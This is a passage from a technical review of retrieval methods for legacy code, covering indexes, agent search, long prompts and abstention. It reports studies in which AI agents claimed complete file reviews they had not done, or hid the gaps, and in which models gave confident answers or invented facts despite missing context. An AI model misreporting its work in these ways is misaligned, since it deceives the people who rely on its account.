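Thoughtworks reported in 2024 that retrieval from such a graph was particularly helpful for legacy code that is "less self-descriptive and cohesive", but gave no measurements. The WeChat results include some measurements, because looking up the definition of every function used amounts to following the graph's links one step. This raised DeepSeek-V3's score by seven points, much less than retrieving similar functions did. Removing the map of the codebase weakened PRAXIS, Jiang and colleagues' method for learning unwritten rules. *MRCoder*,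 which selects code by its calls and by its structural similarity to a first draft, did better than ordinary RAG in every setting on the DevEval test.

Building the graph is often the hard part. Wu and colleagues left graphs out of their comparison, noting that the analysis needed to build them is often impractical, and Thoughtworks found that the effort tends to grow with the size and complexity of the codebase. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) proposes a method that takes less work, in which a language model starts with a small part of the graph and extends it only where the code seems relevant. A partial graph still lacks any link that the analysis has missed, such as the call from NIGHTBILL to NTC04.

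A graph can also have too many links to be useful. If 300 programs include ACCTREC, each is two steps from NIGHTBILL, and following the links retrieves most of the system. The graph narrows a search only if the programmers kept unrelated parts separate, which they didn't do in a tangled system.

Summaries of files and modules can help with questions that can't be answered from a single routine. Lei and colleagues argue that snippets alone are often inadequate for maintaining a legacy COBOL system. However, their layered explanations produced only slight measured gains, and DeepWiki's module summaries did worse than more detailed documentation. Summaries also work best when a module has one main purpose. If a file has accumulated code for billing, printing and address changes over 30 years, its summary will be vague or omit some of these functions.

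### Tests on badly structured code

Few experiments have used code that was already badly structured. RepoEval and the other completion tests draw on open-source projects, many of them well maintained, and Dau and colleagues' main COBOL test consists of short, self-contained exercises. Shen and colleagues changed only the names in ordinary public code. A real legacy system may combine bad names with long routines, copied code and missing documentation, and these faults could well make one another worse.

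*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) is a rare direct comparison of how models handle good and bad code, although it concerns editing, not retrieval. Models refactored code (restructured it without changing its behaviour) that a quality measure called CodeHealth had rated as healthy or unhealthy, and tests checked whether it still worked. Five medium-sized models all broke healthy code less often than unhealthy code, with a relative reduction of about 15 per cent for the weakest model and 30 per cent for the strongest. The difference was less clear for Claude Sonnet. When Claude worked as an agent, only about 5 per cent of its changes broke the code, but the changes were cautious and may leave much of the bad structure in place.

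## Indexes, agent search and very long prompts compared

The three main ways to give a model the code it needs are searching an index, letting an agent explore the files, and putting as much code as possible into one very long prompt. These methods differ in how often they miss relevant code, how much they cost, and how easily a user can notice a failure.

### A semantic index against a delegating agent

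*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed comparison. It used 720 questions from SWE-QA, a benchmark about well-known open-source Python projects, with 48 questions on each of 15 projects. The projects ranged from about 13,000 to 861,000 lines of Python.

One agent used semantic search, with tools to list the project's files, search an index and open a file. The index held chunks of about 500 tokens, and each search returned the ten closest to the query. The agent could search again if the first results were poor.

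The other agent worked as many command-line coding assistants do. A planner handed the exploration to a sub-agent, a second copy of the same model with its own context. The sub-agent ran text searches, read files and returned a short report. This keeps the raw search output, most of which is irrelevant, out of the planner's context. The planner could also explore for itself, but sub-agents made 68.8 per cent of all tool calls.

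Four models each answered every question with both agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer out of 100 against a reference, and a score of 70 or more was a pass.

| Model | Passed, semantic search | Passed, delegated search | Cost per correct answer, semantic | Cost per correct answer, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% | $0.21 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% | $1.05 | $1.53 |
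| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% | $0.18 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% | $0.01 | $0.29 |
| All four | 65.2% | 46.2% | $0.32 | $0.74 |

Semantic search did better with every model, and all four differences were statistically significant. It also did better on all four types of question (what, why, where and how), by roughly 17 to 20 percentage points each. Building the indexes for all 15 projects cost less than a dollar, so including it would change almost nothing. Delegated search was typically faster for the two Gemini 2.5 models and slower for the other two.

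Much of the overall gap comes from Gemini 3 Flash. Without it, semantic search's average lead drops from 19 points to about 9. Gemini 3 Flash was the best of the four models with the index and the worst with delegation, where it made about 45 tool calls per question instead of 9. A team therefore can't assume a model that does well in one kind of agent will do well in another.

The advantage also shrank as the projects got larger. Delegated search had the higher average score only on the mid-sized web framework Django, by 3 points out of 100. On SymPy, the largest project, semantic search still led by 13.7 points. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues describe the margin as narrowing but don't claim that delegated search would eventually win. Some legacy systems have many millions of lines, far more than any of the projects tested.

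### How the two agents failed

The researchers also looked for the cause of every failure, defined as an answer that scored below 50. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the record of the agent's actions to assign each of the 1,621 failures to one of six causes, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 400.

| Cause | Semantic search (631 failures) | Delegated search (990 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Searched at length but never found the right code | 338 (53.6%) | 242 (24.4%) |
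| Answered after little or no reading | 114 (18.1%) | 59 (6.0%) |
| Found the right code but misread it | 108 (17.1%) | 53 (5.4%) |
| Tools returned errors | 53 (8.4%) | 88 (8.9%) |
| Went round in circles or stalled | 18 (2.9%) | 134 (13.5%) |
| Hand-off between planner and sub-agent broke down | 0 | 414 (41.8%) |

The semantic search agent usually failed because it lacked context. It made an average of 12.6 tool calls before answering without the right file. In 14.9 per cent of its failures it reported that the code didn't exist, compared with 8.5 per cent for the delegating agent. This could be a serious mistake on an old system. Someone who asks whether any accounts are exempt from late fees might be told that there is no such rule, because the search never returned the line about status code 7.

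A hand-off broke down when the sub-agent returned nothing usable or the planner failed to use what it returned. On NIGHTBILL, for example, the sub-agent might describe a report program that only prints the fees, and the planner might present this as how the company calculates them. In 91 per cent of these breakdowns, the agent still gave a fluent, confident answer. These are silent failures, in which the user gets a wrong result with no sign of a problem.

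The delegating agent compares better on raw counts than on percentages. In about 2,880 runs each, it failed to find the right code 242 times and the semantic-search agent 338 times, and it misread the right code about half as often. Exploring the files may therefore have been the better way to find code, and the hand-off may have lost that advantage. However, each failure had only one recorded cause, so some runs counted as hand-off breakdowns may also have included a failed search. The breakdowns don't explain the whole gap either. If every one had been a pass, delegated search would have reached about 61 per cent, still below 65.2.

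Newer models have similar trouble reporting what they have and haven't read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had agents review sets of files that fit in the models' contexts. The 12 models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. A file counted as reviewed if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it, yet agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of those runs, the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the gap.

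Fable 5 had the best coverage, but it looked at every file in only 47 of 100 runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file. A team that asks an agent to check every program that uses ACCTREC should therefore compare the log of opened files with the list of those programs rather than rely on the agent's own account.

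### When delegation works

The SWE-QA comparison changed both the search method and the use of a sub-agent, and no agent in it used grep without delegating. It therefore doesn't show that semantic search is better than grep. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues reasonably argue that search method and delegation go together in real products, but a team building its own system can choose them separately.

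The conditions also suited an index, which could not go stale because the project files never changed. Both agents were built in the LangChain software framework with its default tools, and another framework might hand work over more reliably. The agents answered questions but never edited or ran code. Each question also started a new session, whereas the main benefit of delegation, keeping the planner's context tidy, may appear only after hours of work on several tasks.

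When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use sub-agents, the agents covered more of the files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, compared a single agent with three general methods for dividing work among several. They found that the benefit of dividing a task depends on how closely its steps depend on each other. On Terminal Bench, a set of difficult command-line tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 76.7 per cent alone and 67.5 to 71.5 per cent with the three methods. The methods also did worse than the single agent at writing a whole code project from a specification. Most of them did better on research reports and everyday office tasks, which divide more easily. Results with GPT-5.6 Luna were broadly similar.

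Some questions about an old program are easy to divide among sub-agents. To find which programs include ACCTREC, for example, each program can be checked on its own. The question of who pays late fees is harder to divide, because a sub-agent that reads only the fee calculation won't see that the program skipped some accounts 65 lines earlier.

Good instructions can make delegation safer. In *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026), a strong model, GPT-6.1-Sol, kept control of each coding task and delegated the searching, reading and test runs to a much smaller model. On 50 long DeepSWE benchmark tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 alone, 29 with Qwen3.8-27B as its helper, and 30 with MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop. Delegation cut the cost of the large model from $2.11 per task to about $0.70.

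Those results relied on a short instruction that told GPT-6.1-Sol to delegate the legwork but do the main coding itself. Without the instruction, it solved 28 tasks with the Qwen model and only 22 with MiniCPM5-2B. The experiment suggests that the breakdowns on SWE-QA came partly from the particular models and framework, and that a more careful division of work can avoid many of them. It doesn't show that delegating is better than working alone, because GPT-6.1-Sol delegated to copies of itself on 98 per cent of the tasks when it had no smaller model to help.

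### Grep on records of conversations

In *Is Grep All You Need?* (May 2026), Sen, Kasturi and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They gave agents 116 questions about long conversation records, such as when something had happened or what a user had said they preferred. The agents could search the records with either grep or semantic search. The researchers tested five models, each in two different agent programs, for a total of ten combinations.

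When the results went straight into the model's context, grep scored higher in all ten. The margin ranged from 76.7 to 75.0 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, up to 86.2 to 62.9 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the researchers' own agent, Chronos.

Sen and colleagues suggest that grep did well because the answers were often exact dates, numbers or phrases, which a text search finds easily. They warn that semantic search might do better where the evidence is rarely literal, as with the meaning of code. A question about NIGHTBILL's late fees is one such case.

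The advantage of grep also depended on how the agent received the results. In a second version, the same search wrote its results to a file, which the agent had to open. Semantic search then scored higher than grep in five of the ten combinations. The grep score of GPT-5.4 in Codex fell from 93.1 to 55.2 per cent. The choice of agent program could matter as much as the search method. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1 per cent in Chronos but 76.7 per cent in Claude Code.

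There are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. Chronos began each question with the 15 best results of a semantic search, apparently even when the agent could afterwards use only grep, so half of the grep results may come from a mixture of grep and semantic search. The scores also vary between experiments. In a later test with the same questions and all the records, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.0 per cent with grep in Claude Code, compared with 76.7 per cent earlier, and the paper does not explain the difference. In the same later test, semantic search scored slightly higher than grep for that model in Chronos.

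### One agent with and without an index

In *Code Isn't Memory* (June 2026), Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues isolated the effect of an index more cleanly by switching it on and off in one coding agent, SuperCoder, while keeping everything else the same. The agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and attempted 91 real changes to Go, Java and Python projects, three times each. The index combined semantic search, keyword search and a graph of which functions call which. The agent could use grep in both conditions. The researchers also ran OpenCode, a different agent that relies on grep and reading files.

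| | SuperCoder with index | SuperCoder without index | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| At least one gold file among the first five | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Share of all gold files among the first five | 61.1% | 33.0% | 60.1% |
| Cost per solved task | $2.30 | $2.84 | $2.92 |

Gold files are a test's reference set of necessary files, here the files that the real change edited. A file counted only if the agent went to it, not if it merely appeared in search results.

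The index clearly helped SuperCoder, which found the right files far more often with it and solved more tasks for about the same cost per attempt. OpenCode solved a smaller share of tasks than SuperCoder and found a gold file less often, but neither difference was statistically significant. It also found almost the same share of all the gold files, which matters for old code because a correct answer often depends on several files.

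SuperCoder without its index found a gold file far less often than OpenCode and similar tools using the same model, so part of the measured benefit may come from SuperCoder being poor at searching without the index. The researchers work for SuperAGI, which develops SuperCoder, and the agent may well be designed to rely on its index. The gain in solved tasks came largely from Go, where the rate rose from 29.9 to 47.1 per cent, compared with a rise from 45.5 to 47.6 per cent in Python.

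The agent's success at finding a gold file improved most on changes that involved three or more files, rising from 44.9 to 91.3 per cent. The share of these tasks solved rose much less, from 36.2 to 42.0 per cent. The groups were small, and Bhola and colleagues present these figures as exploratory. The results fit the idea that a call graph helps most when the relevant code is spread out, but the agent still often failed to solve the task after finding a gold file.

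### Why all three results can be right

The three studies compared different things. The SWE-QA study compared semantic search with grep by a sub-agent, for questions in plain English. Sen and colleagues compared semantic search with grep directly, but on text where the answers were often exact phrases. Bhola and colleagues added an index to an agent that already had grep. On the same system, a team could therefore find that an index improves its agent, that grep is better for looking up status code 7, and that its planner loses half of what its sub-agents find.

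Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, help explain when semantic search works better than keyword search, and when it works worse. In November they tested how well each could find the files that a change had edited, given a description of the change. The main test used 1,265 descriptions from ten Python projects. They scored each search from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting the right files near the top of the first ten results.

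Part of semantic search's usual lead over keyword search comes from how researchers set up the comparison. Semantic search works best on small chunks, and researchers often run keyword search on the same chunks. When Xue and colleagues let keyword search rank whole files instead, semantic search's lead on edited problem reports shrank from 0.121 to 0.034. On programmers' own descriptions of their changes, a lead of 0.059 to 0.125 remained.

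Semantic search's lead also depended on the wording of the request. It averaged 0.217 in the quarter of cases where the description and the right file shared only common words. In the quarter where they shared the rarest words, it averaged only 0.050, and keyword search did slightly better with whole files. This was only a tendency across groups, and none of the methods the researchers tried could reliably predict from an individual request which kind of search would do better.

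Xue and colleagues had more success by changing the request. A language model added function names, error messages and other terms likely to appear in the code to each description. Keyword search then scored at least as well as semantic search in all four groups of Python descriptions. The model wasn't shown the right files, but its training data may have included these public projects. For NIGHTBILL, it would probably add LATE-FEE, which doesn't occur in the program, instead of LT-CHG. A glossary of the company's abbreviations might help, though they didn't test this.

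An agent can make up for some of this. If it opens NIGHTBILL and sees LT-CHG beside a payment date, it can guess what the field means and search for that name elsewhere. Small models seem to be worse at this, and a semantic index helps them more. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested how well small models find the files relevant to a problem report, with and without colgrep, a semantic search tool written by one of the researchers. An untrained model with 1.7 billion parameters found 26.1 per cent of the needed Python files with grep and 56.5 per cent when it also had colgrep.

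After training on the task, the two agents scored 70.6 and 72.7 per cent, a much smaller difference. The agent with colgrep still did better in seven other programming languages, but the agent with only grep was better at naming the exact function. It scored 25.1 out of 100 on functions, compared with 9.5 with colgrep, although the training had rewarded only finding the right files.

The model may matter more than the search tool. Xue and colleagues gave an agent 96 tasks with each of several search tools, including grep, a keyword index and a semantic index. The share of tasks in which it edited exactly the right files varied by only about 4 percentage points between tools. In a smaller test with different models, that share ranged from 3 to 30 per cent.

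Offering both semantic and keyword search makes sense if a team can do it. When Xue and colleagues merged the two ranked lists, they scored 0.609 on the cases they used for development, compared with 0.550 for semantic search alone and 0.507 for keyword search alone. The combination was also slightly better than semantic search on a separate set of 539 requests from 91 other projects. All of this evidence comes from modern open-source code, not COBOL.

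### Putting the code in a very long prompt

Some models now accept prompts of a million tokens or more, so a team could put a whole small system into the prompt and skip the search. This avoids missed chunks and broken hand-offs, and it need not be very expensive. At the GPT-6.1-Sol prices that Gu and Lin list, a prompt with 512,000 tokens of code costs about $1 to process the first time. While the provider keeps that code in a cache, each further question costs about five cents plus the cost of the answer. The model still has to find the relevant lines in the prompt.

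Researchers at IBM tested this in February on code in three languages. Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, used questions about Python and Java projects, about a COBOL program that calculates Medicare payments to hospitals, and about one of IBM's internal COBOL systems. They put between 32,000 and 512,000 tokens of code into the prompt, and up to 1,024,000 for Java. The models answered each question twice, once by choosing from several options and once in their own words. These are the percentages of correct answers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025:

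| Tokens of code | Medicare COBOL, with options | Medicare COBOL, own words | IBM's COBOL, own words | Java, own words | Python, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 98.4 | 62.3 | 50.0 | 64.0 | 53.1 |
| 64,000 | 92.6 | 70.4 | 48.9 | 57.9 | 46.1 |
| 128,000 | 98.6 | 57.1 | 50.7 | 73.7 | 54.3 |
| 256,000 | 95.5 | 71.4 | 52.9 | 61.4 | 53.8 |
| 512,000 | 94.0 | 32.0 | 52.6 | 55.3 | 44.7 |
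| 1,024,000 | – | – | – | 53.5 | – |

On the Medicare program at 32,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.4 per cent right with answer options and 62.3 per cent without them. Someone who asks about NIGHTBILL has no answer options to offer, so the lower figure is more relevant.

Length may not be the only cause of the fall to 32.0 per cent at 512,000 tokens. Maharaj and colleagues divided the COBOL questions among the different lengths, so the longest prompt came with different questions, which may have been harder to answer freely. Judging by the percentages, each length had only about 50 to 70 questions. The scores also didn't fall steadily as the prompts grew longer. The second-longest prompt gave the best score, and on IBM's own COBOL the score stayed close to 50 per cent throughout.

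The Java test shows the effect of prompt length more reliably because it used the same 114 questions at every length. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 64.0 per cent with the shortest prompt to 53.5 per cent with the longest, with some large swings in between. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, from 71.9 to 69.3 per cent. For these two models, longer prompts lowered scores somewhat, but much less than the Medicare result suggests. Newer models may do better, but the study didn't test any.

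### Where the relevant code is, and what surrounds it

Maharaj and colleagues also placed the code that a question depended on at the start, middle or end of a prompt full of unrelated code. In a separate test, they left the relevant code in place and inserted an irrelevant piece of code at each of these positions. They used different models for these tests, all with open weights. The table gives the percentages of correct answers for three of these models on COBOL, with 128,000 tokens of code and no answer options.

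| Model | Relevant code at start | Relevant code in middle | Relevant code at end | Irrelevant piece at start | Irrelevant piece in middle | Irrelevant piece at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 40.0 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 54.7 |
| Granite-4-8B | 20.0 | 32.0 | 69.3 | 34.7 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-thinking | 69.3 | 65.3 | 70.7 | 65.3 | 68.0 | 57.3 |

The position of the relevant code in the prompt made a large difference to Llama and Granite. Granite, a small model, got 20.0 per cent right when the code was at the start and 69.3 per cent when it was at the end, where it outperformed the far larger Llama. Position made little difference to Qwen, which reasons before it answers. The pattern was similar but weaker for Java, where Granite rose from 39.5 to 64.0 per cent. A team that uses an older or smaller model should probably put the most relevant code last and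 check whether this helps.

The results with irrelevant code are harder to interpret. Maharaj and colleagues conclude that models are easily distracted, but moving the irrelevant piece usually changed the score by only a few points. The largest change in the table is Qwen's drop from 68.0 to 57.3 per cent when the piece moved from the middle to the end. The experiment also had no condition without the extra piece, and the rest of the prompt was already mostly irrelevant code, so it can't show how much harm the piece itself did.

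The inserted code also had nothing in common with the correct answer. In an old system, the more dangerous distraction is code that looks right, such as the late-fee routine for another region or a copy of NIGHTBILL from before 2019. A long prompt that contains the whole codebase will include all such code. A search may return it too, but the team can filter or label the results before they reach the model.

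Even shorter prompts can contain too much irrelevant code, which is why adding retrieved blocks did not consistently help in the *MRCoder* experiments. A prompt that holds the whole system includes every block, relevant or not. Neither these experiments nor IBM's compared such a prompt with a good search on the same questions, so they don't show which a team should choose when a system is small enough to fit.

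Removing all the irrelevant code doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *RepoReasoner* (2026) gave models exactly the code they needed for questions involving several files of a project. The best model tested, DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, answered 69.1 per cent correctly at the first attempt. Current models would very likely do better, but a model can still misread the code it has. The semantic-search agent did so in 108 of its failures on SWE-QA, and a better search or a longer prompt would not have corrected those answers.

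## Detecting insufficient context and declining to answer

Context can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. For example, the search that left ACCTREC in eighth place returned several chunks about late fees but not the record layout. A search for the five best matches returns five chunks whether or not the answer is among them, so the results don't show that anything is missing. The model seldom notices the gap, as in OpenHands' failure on the RAG engine.

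Under the test in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), context is sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The facts may be spread over several passages, but the context must also contain the links between them. A passage about where Bob's mother was born, for example, doesn't establish where Bob was born.

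This test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can use it on live questions. However, it checks only whether the context contains an answer, not whether that answer is true. The 2011 guide alone is sufficient context for a question about the fee limit because it gives a definite figure, $50. If the search also returns the code, which sets the limit at $75, the context becomes contradictory and therefore insufficient. That would be a useful warning, but it depends on retrieving both the guide and the code. A team with an old system needs a stricter standard, under which context is sufficient only if it contains everything a correct answer depends on.

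Models can apply the original definition fairly well. With one worked example in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels on 93 per cent of 115 general-knowledge items that the researchers had chosen to be difficult.

### Answers without enough context

Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models from 2024 less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 per cent of questions without retrieved passages and 52 per cent with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100 to 18.6 per cent. Some of this fall is desirable, since the passages often contained the answer. But when they didn't, all the models tested often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

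The stronger models answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly despite insufficient context. In some cases the model had learned the answer in training, or the passages supplied the one fact it lacked. In others the question had only two possible answers, and the model may have been right by chance. A system that declined every question with insufficient context would lose all these correct answers.

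The loss would probably be smaller on private code, because a model can't have learned NIGHTBILL's rules in training. It would still have a fair chance of guessing correctly whether NIGHTBILL exempts any accounts from late fees, but nobody should change the program because of a guess.

To keep more of the correct answers, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the language model's estimate of its own confidence. A simple statistical model predicted the risk of a wrong answer from these two inputs, and the system declined to answer when the risk was too high. The share of correct answers among the questions it answered rose by 2 to 10 per cent, although the sufficiency label added nothing for Gemma 27B on one set of questions. Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" was less successful, because the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

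### How readily models decline

The largest test of whether models decline to answer when they should is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests 20 models on 20 sets of questions. More than 35,000 of the questions have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, and others lack a necessary detail, such as the weight of a dog that needs medicine. The models did well on questions that nobody can answer, but struggled with the other types. Model size made almost no difference. On average, Llama 3.1 declined about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

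In two direct comparisons, training models to reason reduced the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined by an average of 24 per cent. In one test, researchers deleted the facts from mathematics problems and left only the final questions. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts. They sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

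These models are now old, and later evidence is mixed. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) again found that reasoning models, this time from six families, tended to decline less well than versions without the reasoning training. But some current models seldom guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge without retrieval. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining or answering in part, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates, at 4 per cent. On the first version of the test, which used a somewhat different set of questions, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis (2025) reported was 28 per cent, for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

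A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current version of the test, at 79 per cent, and the highest net score (right answers minus wrong ones), at 67. It therefore answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 per cent it didn't get right. The test doesn't measure how these models behave when they receive passages that cover only part of a question.

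A direct instruction can help when the reference material covers only part of a question. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models three-part questions with material that covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71 per cent of the uncovered parts. The rate fell to zero when Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and point out any part it didn't cover. With the same instruction, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 90 to 6 per cent, but the model also failed to answer 7 per cent of the parts that the material did cover.

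The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations. For example, the material gave 6.5 as the English test score that most courses require, and a model presented it as the score for all of them. Haiku, which also graded the answers, found added or exaggerated claims in only 2 per cent of the covered parts of its own answers, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17 per cent of the same parts. The test has only 30 cases, all written by Mohammadi.

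A similar instruction worked much less well in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026). They told 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the passages lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 per cent of 300 such questions, and refused up to 29.7 per cent of 300 questions that they could have answered from the passages. Model size can't fully explain the difference, because Mohammadi's Llama model was also small. The form of the reply may have mattered more. Mohammadi's models could answer one part of a question and decline another, whereas the 12 open models had to give a very short answer or refuse outright.

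### Checking the context first

A separate program can also check the context before the model writes an answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao propose one such check, RINSE, which adds up three scores. They measure whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model classifies the passages as sufficient when given all of them together.

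The researchers tested RINSE on pairs of examples, one with sufficient context and one without. Across six datasets, it scored the sufficient example higher 83.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 78.4 per cent for a frontier model and 50 per cent for chance. On one dataset of invented news stories, which no model could have learned in training, RINSE reached 77.3 per cent, while methods that relied on a generated answer did barely better than chance. Private code is equally unfamiliar to a model, but all six datasets consist of ordinary text, not code. The test was also easier than live use, where a system must judge a single example without another to compare it with.

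Chen, Hua and Xiao also show that a test of this kind can easily mislead if its unanswerable questions are unrelated to the passage. On one dataset, counting the words that a question shared with the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3 per cent of the time. When people had written the unanswerable questions about the passage itself, the figure was only 57.3 per cent. A team testing a system built on NIGHTBILL should therefore use unanswerable questions about the program, such as why it skips status code 7, rather than unrelated ones, such as how to book annual leave.

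Another approach is to list the facts that an answer requires and look for each one. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) describes a system that answers only if the passages state every required fact and the facts together lead to the answer. Otherwise it declines and lists what is missing. Checking each fact separately helps because a single absent fact, such as one of two dates in a comparison, is easy to miss in an overall judgement. But the method is reliable only if the list is right. If the question is who pays late fees, the list might contain "overdue accounts" and "the fee rule" but nothing about exemptions, because the system has no indication that any exist.

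A system that detects missing information can search for it. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which one agent compares the retrieved passages and a draft answer with the question, identifies any gap and requests another search. Google reports that the product answered 90.1 per cent of 824 difficult questions correctly while choosing among four document collections. On NIGHTBILL, a second search could well find ACCTREC, but it could not find the reason for status code 7. Rashtchian and Juan give no figures for questions that none of the collections can answer.

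### The Retrieval-Confidence Layer

The Retrieval-Confidence Layer is a check of this kind for private code. *RCL* (Ravuri, 2026) starts from the problem that a model can often fill a gap about a public library from memory, but has never seen a company's internal functions. When the search misses one of these functions, the model may invent a plausible call to one that doesn't exist.

The layer sits between the search and the model, and works as follows:

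1. Static analysis lists the functions, classes and other items that code at the chosen place in the program is likely to depend on.
2. Coverage is the share of these items that the search retrieved.
3. Each missing item gets a novelty score from 0 to 1. The score is high if its name is rare in public code, if the name looks like internal code, or if a language model reports that it is unfamiliar. The layer takes the mean for all the missing items.
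4. The layer calculates confidence = coverage × (1 − novelty).
5. If confidence is below a chosen threshold, the layer searches specifically for the missing items. If it is still too low after a fixed number of searches, the model writes the code anyway, and the system labels the result for human review.

Suppose a change to NIGHTBILL depends on five items and the search returns four. The missing one is ACCTREC, with a novelty of 0.8. Coverage is 4/5, or 0.8, and confidence is coverage × (1 − novelty), or 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16. Because this is below the threshold of 0.5, the layer would search for ACCTREC. If it found the file, nothing would be missing and confidence would rise to 1.

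The formula has a serious flaw, because losing more context can raise the score. Take a change with 20 dependencies:

| Missing items | Coverage | Mean novelty | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with novelty 0.9 | 19/20 = 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.095 |
| The same one, and nine with novelty 0.1 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The second search is worse, since it lacks the same unfamiliar item and nine others. Yet its confidence is more than four times as high, because the nine familiar items lower the mean novelty. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the first search but not the second. Using the highest novelty among the missing items instead of the mean would fix this, giving a confidence of 0.095 for the first search and 0.05 for the second.

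A better formula would still depend on the list of dependencies. Static analysis would miss the call from NIGHTBILL to NTC04 because the name NTC04 comes from a control file, and it can't list the night shift's rule about reruns. The layer could therefore report full confidence when something essential is missing. The layer also requires the location in the program where the new code will go, so it doesn't suit a general question about late fees. Ravuri acknowledges that static analysis is incomplete, and that asking a model to rate its own familiarity with an item is circular.

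In a very small pilot, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote code for nine requests on an invented codebase of 16 methods. The layer triggered another search for only three of them. On those three, calls to methods that didn't exist fell from seven to three, and the share of required methods that the code called rose from 39.3 to 52.4 per cent. Ravuri got these results by counting method names, without compiling the code or running any tests.

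Chance may account for part of the improvement, as the model wrote each piece of code only once. On the six requests that the layer didn't change, the model received identical context from both systems, yet it invented three calls without the layer and four with it. The pilot also doesn't report how often the layer missed wrong code or flagged correct code.

The layer is designed for Java, where an invented method normally causes a compilation error, so a team would find the mistake quickly. Code that calls real methods but breaks an unwritten rule is more likely to fail silently, and the pilot didn't measure such errors.

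### Uncertainty about what the search found

A system can also estimate how uncertain it is about each piece of retrieved code. *Beyond "What to Retrieve"* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) describes one such system, OpenCoder. It ranks uncertain items lower, drops the bottom 30 per cent from each source, and has a model write five versions of the requested function. It then runs tests and returns the first version that passes. If none passes, it tries to repair one.

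The researchers compared OpenCoder with ordinary RAG and with a version that kept the testing and repair but ignored uncertainty. The table gives the number of tasks that the two tested models solved. For the last ten tasks, the system could access only part of the repository.

| Model and tasks | Ordinary RAG | RAG with testing and repair | OpenCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 32 tasks | 18 | 25 | 25 |
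| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 32 tasks | 22 | 27 | 25 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 10 tasks with partial context | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10 tasks with partial context | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Testing and repair did as well as OpenCoder or better in every row, so estimating uncertainty brought no measurable benefit. With partial context, it seems to have made results worse. Sah and colleagues suggest that the filter discarded useful code when little was available, which is a particular risk on a system with little documentation.

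The uncertainty estimates were also unreliable as a warning. On ten tasks using Gemini, OpenCoder's uncertainty score was higher for a failed answer than for a successful one in 90.5 per cent of comparisons. With GPT-4o-mini, the figure was only 16.7 per cent, so higher uncertainty usually indicated success. The system was moderately good at spotting functions it had retrieved by mistake, but it could not detect a necessary function that the search had never returned, because it scores only retrieved functions.

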